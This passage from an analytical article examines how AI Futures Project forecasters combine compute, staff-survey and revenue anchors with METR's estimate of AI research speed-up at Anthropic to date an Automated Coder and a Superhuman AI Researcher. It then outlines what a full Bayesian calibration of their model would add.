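The two surveys are also not strictly comparable. The 2025 figure is the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 2026 figure is a geometric mean. Lifland and colleagues accept that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that the growth rate holds unless this bias has increased considerably. It could have done so if different employees answered the second survey, or if a new system impressed them more.

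They also get a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but they make a different correction. Mythos Preview was more capable than Anthropic's long-run trend would predict for its release date, so they treat it as if it had been released later, which spreads the same rise over more time. Kokotajlo lengthened the figure to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

We can check Kokotajlo's medians against the two surveys by running them backwards. An uplift of 2 in August 2026 with 5-month doublings implies 1.22 in September 2025, close to the first survey, and 1.57 in April 2026, far below the second. A METR trial found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. With that uplift and 5-month doublings, the Automated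 Coder would be 44 months away instead of 21.

### Three anchors that agree

The third anchor is the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index, so at 15 points a year, revenue should grow tenfold a year. The forecasters used five- to sevenfold annual growth because they expected growth to slow. They also had to guess how much revenue a company would have when it achieved an Automated Coder. At sixfold annual growth, a tenfold error in that guess moves the forecast date by 15 months.

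All three anchors gave Kokotajlo similar dates. He had guessed the parameters before seeing the results, so he was struck that the anchors agreed "independently", and he became somewhat more confident. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift method before choosing his uplift parameters.

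The anchors share a forecaster, and they also feed into the same equations, with the same projections of compute and staff. The same events can affect all of them, as when better coding agents lengthen time horizons, speed up programmers and bring in revenue. Anthropic's coding tool alone was earning $2.5 billion a year by February 2026.

The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence if their errors are correlated. Suppose that each method's date has a standard deviation of 12 months. The average of the three then has a standard deviation of 6.9 months if the errors are independent, but 11.2 months if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8. In the correlated case, using three methods instead of one reduces the standard deviation by only 0.8 months.

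Close agreement can be a sign of shared errors. In the same example, three independent methods would give dates within three months of each other about 2 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the correlated ones. Kokotajlo's small increase in confidence is reasonable, but it would be a mistake to treat the anchors as three separate pieces of evidence.

The forecasters combine the anchors as a weighted mixture, in which each run uses one method. This avoids overconfidence, because mixing three similar distributions gives a distribution about as wide as each of them. But it also means that two good measurements can't combine into a more precise estimate, even when their errors are independent.

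Forecasters also disagreed widely even though the anchors agreed. The table gives each forecaster's August forecasts for the Automated Coder, including their own adjustments for what the model leaves out and assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
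| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters used the same equations and had seen the same record, so the 40-year gap between their latest dates comes from their parameter choices and adjustments. One of them, replying to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, guessed that the biggest difference outside the explicit parameters was "a pure vibes-level difference" about how soon coding agents would reach the milestone. To allow for structural error in the model, Halstead lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent, and by 2035 from nearly 90 to 80 percent.

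### Filtering the runs after METR's investigation

METR's November report on Anthropic gave the forecasters their first direct observation of the feedback loop. From its figures, Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone (1 plus 80 percent of the 0.9 increase). They kept their existing parameter distributions and discarded the runs that didn't match this speed-up. This is approximate Bayesian computation with a single summary statistic, and it is the closest the project has come to a Bayesian calibration.

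The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in the remaining runs was February 2027. Lifland and colleagues then also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, which constrained the growth of the speed-up as well as its level, and the dates moved later. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means that the excess over 1 doubled every 3.3 months, which is slower than in most runs that reach 1.7 by November.

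They compared the result with simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Model runs filtered on the November speed-up | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extrapolated at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Automation levels that Anthropic reports | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |

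These methods aren't independent either, since they all rely heavily on recent information from Anthropic, but their disagreement is useful. Three of the four extrapolations give dates in the second half of 2027, and the filtered runs are the outlier.

The filter may be part of the reason. Under the August distributions, a speed-up of 1.7 had less than a 4 percent chance, so the surviving runs come from the edge of the prior. They combine parameter values that the forecasters considered unlikely and may not have thought about carefully. They also start with better research taste, typically equal to a median human researcher's in September 2026.

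The filter also treats 1.7 as if METR had measured it exactly. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total acceleration corresponds to 1.24 to 2.6 for AI's part. Suppose the prior for AI's part had a median of 1.2 and a 4 percent chance of exceeding 1.7, with a lognormal distribution for the excess over 1. If METR's range were a 90 percent interval, the posterior median would be about 1.4. Weighting the runs by their likelihood would therefore have produced a smaller revision than the filter did.

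Such a prior wouldn't have been unusual. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR's team didn't expect substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But a forecaster could also decide that the old model has the wrong form and give it less weight than this calculation does. Lifland and colleagues considered whether wrong parameter values or wrong equations explained the miss, and came to no firm conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher nevertheless moved from about 2030 to 2027.

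The anchors' agreement in August did not indicate this miss because the anchors only determine when AI can automate coding. METR's estimate concerns how much automation speeds up progress as a whole, which depends on equations common to all three.

Lifland and colleagues stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In Kwa's equation, with α at 0.21, labour has to increase 12-fold to make software progress 1.7 times as fast. The Indian Express reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal system rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. These self-reports match the required increase only if α is near the middle of Kwa's range, since the requirement is 34-fold with α at 0.15 and 6-fold with α at 0.3.

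According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic considers the redacted evidence proprietary, so outsiders can't easily improve on these calculations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

### What a full Bayesian calibration would add

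A full calibration would use all the evidence at once instead of choosing one anchor per run. Each kind of evidence would have its own measurement equation linking the recorded data to the quantities in the forecasting model.

| Evidence | What it mainly constrains | Errors to model |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons and benchmark indices | Growth of capability | Ceilings and flaws common to several tests |
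| Randomised trials of uplift | Present speed-up | Who agrees to take part |
| Staff surveys | Growth of the speed-up | Exaggeration that may change over time |
| Revenue | Growth of capability, loosely | Prices, and compute set aside for customers |
| Compute and staff numbers | Inputs to research | Incomplete disclosure |
| METR's estimate for Anthropic | Effect of automation on progress | Its wide range and the share due to AI |

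The survey equation, for example, could be:

reported excess = *k* × true excess × random error

Here *k* is an unknown exaggeration factor with its own prior. If *k* is constant, repeated surveys determine the growth of the excess but not its level, which a single good trial could determine. If *k* may drift, the posterior for growth widens too. The forecaster no longer has to decide in advance whether a reported uplift of 4 reflects a true uplift of 4 or 2, and every draw from the posterior pairs a present uplift with a compatible doubling time.

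A joint likelihood would also give proper weight to evidence against rapid automation, such as Naam's data on slow growth in the length of real tasks at OpenAI. A filter that only checks METR's speed-up does not use these data. With the joint likelihood, runs in which practical usefulness rises quickly would lose weight unless the measurement equations could explain the slow growth.

MCMC should easily compute the posterior for a model as small as Kwa's, which has eight parameters and two equations that are quick to solve. The AI Futures Model would be harder because it has 33 parameters, and many of their posteriors would match their priors. Comparing the width of each parameter's distribution before and after calibration would show which ones. The developers could then say which disagreements the next year of data might resolve and which will remain matters of judgement, such as how research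 taste behaves above the human level.

The noise model would need as much care as the equations. Companies train or release a new leading system every few months, so one exceptional system can dominate the recent data on uplift, revenue and benchmark scores at once. Treating the three series as independent would count the same lucky training run three times. A state-space model would avoid this by representing capability as a single underlying variable with process noise and giving each series its own measurement equation.

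METR's November estimate could also be used to test hindcasts from rival versions of the model, calibrated on data up to August 2026. It would count against versions in which automation hardly affects overall progress, but one outcome at one company isn't enough to identify the right equations. Similar investigations at other companies would provide more tests.

A forecaster at the AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should reduce the forecast's uncertainty on average but could easily increase it. If progress is slower than expected, the likely dates move into years when compute and staff grow more slowly, and the same uncertainty about how much progress remains then spans more years.
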